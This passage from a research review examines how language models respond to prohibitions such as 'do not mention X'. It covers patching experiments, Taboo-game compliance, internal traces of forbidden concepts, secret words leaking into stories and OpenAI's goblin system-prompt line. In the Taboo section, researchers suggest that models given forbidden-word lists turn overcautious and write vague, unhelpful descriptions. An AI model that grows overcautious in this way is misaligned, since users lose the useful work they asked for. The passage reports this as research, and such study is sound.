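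Swaps in layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect. In successes, swaps in the late layers made the word more likely, by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. In failures, they made it less likely, by as much as 0.15 at layer 24. So in those failures, the model's state made the forbidden word more likely with the prohibition than without it, as expected from priming.

The patching results show that the prohibition's effect is present in the late layers, but they don't show that most failures involve rebound. Swapping the residual stream after the final layer necessarily reproduces the other run's answer, so the result at layer 27 only restates the difference between P₀ and P₁. The sample also overrepresents low-pressure failures, in which the prohibition raised the word's probability most. Rana chose 250 prompts spread evenly over the five pressure ranges, with equal numbers of failures and successes,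 which gave low-pressure failures twice their natural share. Of all 624 failures, 438 came from the highest range, where the prohibition lowered the probability on average.

### Failures of "not" without a forbidden word

Studies of ordinary negation help show how a "not" can have too little effect even without priming, since the prompts in these studies often don't contain the wrong answer.

In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) also use the phrase "pink elephant", but they mean that negation is a problem people overlook in language models. Their work, published as *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another when the examples differ in negation, in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian. It doesn't test instructions to avoid a subject. They found that larger models may handle negation better, unlike the older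 models Truong and colleagues tested.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that a model can register a "not" internally without changing its answer. They gave six open models sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." and compared the scores of a right and a wrong ending. The right ending scored higher in 92–97% of sentences without the "not", but in only 45–58% of sentences with it.

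A model that ignored the "not" would nearly always have kept its original preference, so it would have scored far below the second range, even though that range looks like guessing. In 95–98% of pairs, the "not" moved the scores in the right direction, but often not far enough to reverse the preference. Similarly, many prohibitions in Rana's data lowered a word's probability but still left it the most likely word.

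Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which promoted the ending that would have been right without the "not". When they prevented those layers from drawing on most of the prompt, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. These are the best results across all the layers they tried, so they overstate the improvement a little.

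This is hard to reconcile with the other internal studies. Attention in the later layers made the unwanted word less likely in Rana's experiments but more likely in Zhou and colleagues', while Mann and colleagues found the strongest effects in the middle layers. The studies used different models, prompts and methods, and there may be no single place where negation fails.

Zhou and colleagues also found that models process "not" mainly by constructing a meaning for the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". Suppressing "gas" plays a smaller part. This may not carry over well to prohibitions, because "not gas" leaves a few obvious alternatives, while "do not mention Stanford" doesn't suggest anything in particular to say instead.

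Newer and larger models still have trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions like "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37–71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the rate fell with model size, from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion.

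The question never mentions Madrid, so priming by a named word can't be the cause. Models were also more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in, which matches Rana's finding about semantic pressure. Yoon and colleagues explain both results by how models process negation. The "not" weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and promotes a favored alternative from the same category, such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, this correction is too weak to prevent that answer. When the favored alternative is the original answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it.

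Based on this diagnosis, the researchers designed a training objective that requires a larger shift when the original answer is more confident. It reduced the failures and harmed general ability less than standard fine-tuning did. They didn't test it on prohibitions, but the same idea could plausibly help with high-pressure words.

The wording of a negation can matter as much as its presence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, depending on whether they used "not" or a negative adjective such as "incorrect". A result for "do not mention" may therefore not hold for "avoid" or "never bring up".

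Hasan and colleagues also cite a finding that open models endorse prohibited actions 77% of the time. It comes from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, in which Elkins and Chun (2026) asked models whether they agreed with statements about moral dilemmas. They note that they did not test whether models obey instructions. Four small open models appeared to endorse an action 24% of the time when the statement was "They should" do it and 77% of the time when it was "They should not". But the scoring counted any disagreement with "should not" as endorsement, which Elkins and Chun found over-counts real endorsement by 38%.

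## 2026: models that avoid the word but not its influence

The evidence of rebound so far comes from small open models, mostly giving one-word answers. In 2026, researchers asked models for whole descriptions and stories, which give them more ways to avoid a forbidden word. The models usually avoided the word, but it often still affected what they wrote.

### Compliance in a game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word so that others can guess it, without using the forbidden words on the card. Those are usually the most natural words for the description, so semantic pressure is high. *Don't Say It!* tested two open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on 194 cards from an Italian edition. Both models wrote descriptions of up to 30 words, and GPT-OSS-20B was run both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

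The researchers compared three ways of forbidding the words. The simplest was to list them in the prompt and tell the model not to use them or any word with the same root. The second, output blocking, set the probability of the relevant tokens to zero so the model couldn't produce them. In one version, the researchers banned the tokens before the model started writing. In another, their software let the model finish each word, compared its root with those of the forbidden words, and made the model choose again if one matched. The third method was steering. The researchers left the forbidden words out of the prompt, found a direction in Gemma's internal state associated with each one, and pushed the state away from those directions at every step.

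The table gives the share of descriptions that followed the rules of the game.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words absent from the prompt | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocking, tokens banned in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Blocking, word by word | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
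| Steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

The prohibition made the models use the forbidden words less often. The share of Gemma's descriptions that contained a forbidden word verbatim fell from 52.1% to 2.6%. Even for GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, the share fell from 55.2% to 16.0%. Rana's model broke the rule far more often at high semantic pressure, but Rana's prompts had only one natural answer, whereas a model can write a 30-word description without using a particular word.

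Blocking forbidden phrases in advance can also remove common words. The ban for a card that forbids "per la miseria" removed 2,171 tokens, including the Italian for "for" and "the". The word-by-word version avoids this but takes more computation. Blocked models, whose prompt hadn't told them to avoid the target, also gave it away more often. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning did so in 17.5% of blocked descriptions, compared with 3.1% when the prompt listed the forbidden words. These giveaways are why blocking scores below prompting for the reasoning version, even though it almost eliminated the forbidden words.

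Steering often made Gemma switch from Italian to another language. This happened in 45% of the steered descriptions shown to human guessers, compared with 6% of the blocked ones and none of the prompted ones. The switching may explain some of steering's modest compliance, since a description in English is unlikely to contain a forbidden Italian word.

People guessed the target from 23% of the prompted descriptions, 38% of the blocked ones and 31% of the steered ones. The researchers suspect that a model with a list of forbidden words becomes overcautious and writes vague descriptions. That is plausible, but judging from the percentages, there were only about 64 prompted and 63 blocked descriptions, so the gap between their rates is less than two standard errors. Blocked descriptions that gave away the target would also have raised the blocked rate. For descriptions written by people, the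 rate was 85% to 95%.

### What remains inside the model

A model can leave a word out of its answer and still represent it internally. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on nine of Anthropic's Claude models, from the Claude 3 generation to Opus 4.1. The prompt told each model to copy out a sentence and, while writing, either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it.

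To measure the result, Lindsey recorded a model's internal state when a user asked it to talk about aquariums, then subtracted its average state for 100 other words. The difference was a direction that represented aquariums. Lindsey then measured how closely the model's state pointed in that direction while it copied the sentence, and repeated the process for 50 words.

All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most of them represented it more strongly than unrelated words. The difference between the two instructions was usually larger in the older models. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation stayed above the baseline through the last layer. In Opus 4 and 4.1, it had faded by then, so it had essentially no effect on the output. Other researchers have since found the same difference between the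 two instructions in 14 open models, from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size.

Lindsey's main comparison doesn't show whether telling a model not to think about a word has any effect beyond that of mentioning the word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a different tool, which lists the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say later. A concept appeared on the list less often when the model was told not to think about it than when it was told to, but much more often than when the prompt never mentioned the concept.

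Anthropic's researchers also tried prompts that mentioned the concept without any instruction about it, a comparison that most studies of rebound lack. On two of their three tasks, "do not think about X" left the concept on the list about as often as the bare mention did, so the "not" had little effect. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task kept it off the list much more often than the bare mention did. That would be useful for writing prompts, but it may depend on the measure. In the 14 open models, tested with Lindsey's method, the "irrelevant" wording gave no more control than "don't think".

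Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for forbidden concepts inside Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state whether a concept is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and self-harm, with requests such as "Describe an arctic environment." Some prompts contained only the request. Others added an instruction to include the concept, not to mention it, or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers.

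Halfway through the model's layers, the average score was 0.26 when the prompt didn't mention the concept, 0.83 when it forbade the concept and 0.90 when it asked for the concept. The scores usually followed this order, but at a few early layers forbidden concepts scored as high as requested ones or slightly higher. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that this pattern falls short of the full white bear effect, in which a forbidden concept would be easier to recover than a mentioned one.

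The 0.83 is less striking than it looks, because these scores come from probing the model's state at the words for the concept in the prompt. A trace of "white bear" is expected there. Scores were also high when the prompt described the concept without naming it, but a description still conveys the concept.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that explicit mentions fell from 10% with no prohibition to 0% with one. They appear to have calculated the 0% after removing the failures, since their methods exclude any output that broke the prohibition. The 0% covers 375 outputs, compared with 408 for the prompts without a prohibition. If the missing 33 all broke the prohibition, the real rate was about 8%, which is too close to 10% to show that the prohibition had any effect.

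The remaining outputs were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs written with no prohibition (similarity scores of 0.285 versus 0.273). Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as leakage. But banning an unrelated concept, such as flowers instead of white bears, raised the score further, to about 0.30. Any ban seems to raise the similarity somewhat, so the increase is weak evidence that the forbidden concept itself leaked.

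### Secret words in stories

The evidence from longer stories is much stronger. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. They used 15 words, including "violin", "patience" and "Tuesday". The same model then read two stories with different secrets and tried to pick the one written with a given secret word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

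Thematic leakage occurs when a forbidden word shapes the topic, setting or imagery of a text that never uses it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose secret word was "violin", wrote about a woman who finds an old stringed instrument, tightens its strings and draws a bow across them. Claude Opus 4.6, whose secret word was "lighthouse", wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

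The table shows how often the guesser picked the right story. In a separate test, the guesser saw a single story and had up to 20 attempts to name the secret. The last column gives the number of successes in 30 trials when the instruction was not to mention the word.

| Model | "Do not mention" | "Actively avoid" | Exact word named (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
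| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, and these figures may not hold for them.

Holtzman and West's significance tests overstate the certainty, because the roughly 420 trials per model reuse the same 15 stories. But the result holds for other words. The top four models in the table scored between 60% and 78% with 15 randomly chosen nouns and with 15 words that each model picked. Detecting the clues in the text also doesn't depend on a model recognizing its own habits, since Opus matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87% of the time.

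When the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy ("Your word is 'violin'"), the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models in the main analysis. The instruction not to mention the word lowered this by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and from 99% to slightly below chance for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the guesser was right 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

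For most models, then, forbidding the word left less of a trace than assigning it. Forbidding it still left more of a trace than giving the model no word at all. When one of the two stories came from a model with no secret, the guesser could pick out the story with the secret 70% to 80% of the time for the top four models. So the prohibition brought the subject into the stories, even though no story used the word.

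Holtzman and West say that the secret word did not appear in any story in any condition. That would include the stories written without a secrecy instruction, which is surprising. If this is correct, the instruction did not cause the word's absence.

Under the "actively avoid" instruction, models had to write about something completely unrelated and avoid all associated themes, imagery and word choices. Six of the seven models overdid the avoidance. With "patience" as its secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. A guesser looking for patience will choose the other story, so the scores fall below 50%. But a guesser who knew about the instruction and reversed its choice would be right 91% of the time for GPT-5.4.

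By this measure, the secret word was easier to identify under "actively avoid" than under "do not mention" for GPT-5.4, Gemini, Grok and Sonnet, whose scores were further from 50%. Llama and Opus scored a little closer to 50%, and only DeepSeek's score was near 50%. Under "actively avoid", Sonnet also set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse", so anyone who read the whole set could have worked out that secret from the exception.

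This matters most when a reader already has a short list of possible secrets. When guessers had no list, the stronger instruction worked very well. Across all seven models, they named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials under "do not mention" but only 2 of 210 under "actively avoid".

Leakage also depends on how much freedom the model has. Short jokes gave scores near 50%, largely because the models kept telling the same ones. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Jokes with a long setup leaked the secret in most models, but five-paragraph essays clearly leaked it only in Llama. Holtzman and West suggest that a story requires many small choices and that a short prompt gives the model little besides the secret to base them on. If so, a forbidden subject might leak less in a real chatbot with a long system prompt, but they didn't test one.

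Larger models appeared to leak more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 84%. In the Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 59%, and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models scored 83% to 84%. However, in these experiments each model normally read its own stories, so the small models may have left clues that they were too weak to detect.

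### Goblins and prompting advice

In 2026, OpenAI's system prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, twice included the line "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. The line also prohibited talking about any other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the problem to training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward that favored answers comparing things to goblins and similar creatures. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI trained later models on earlier models' outputs. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its goblin mentions.

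OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins when they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added the instruction as a stopgap.

OpenAI's account doesn't give the rate of goblin mentions with and without the instruction, and the other experiments don't clearly predict how the two rates would compare. Training had made goblin mentions more common, so a prohibition had more of them to prevent. But "goblin" is an unlikely word at most points in an answer about code, and Rana found that prohibitions were least effective for unlikely words. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines removed, so users could make the comparison themselves.

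OpenAI and Anthropic have long advised developers to say what a model should do, not only what it shouldn't. The goblin line doesn't follow this advice, since it offers no alternative to creature metaphors. The advice has some experimental support, but less than its popularity suggests. Castricato and colleagues named a Grey Elephant in every prompt that forbade a Pink one, so their results can't show how much the alternative helped.

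Holtzman and West came closer to a test by telling the model, in one condition, to keep its secret and focus on a second word, a decoy. For Llama, the guesser's score on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while its score on the decoy was 71%. For DeepSeek and Opus, the score on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points. The decoy didn't redirect Sonnet. Across five models, guessers with 20 attempts named the real secret in 12 of 75 stories written with a decoy, compared with 44 of 150 written without one.

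In a chatbot, the decoy would be the subject the deployer wants, so leaking it would be fine. But Holtzman and West didn't test a second word without the instruction to focus on it, so any extra word in a short prompt might have diluted the influence of the first.

A developer could also leave the forbidden subject out of the prompt and give only the positive instruction. Whether that's wise depends on how often the model would mention the subject if the prompt didn't forbid it. In the Taboo study, about two thirds or more of the descriptions broke the rules when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, so prohibiting the words was clearly better than leaving them out. For a subject that would rarely come up anyway, leaving it out may be safer. Output blocking doesn't require naming the subject in the prompt, but it needs a fixed list of words, so it can't block a subject like American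 universities, which a model can discuss in many different words.
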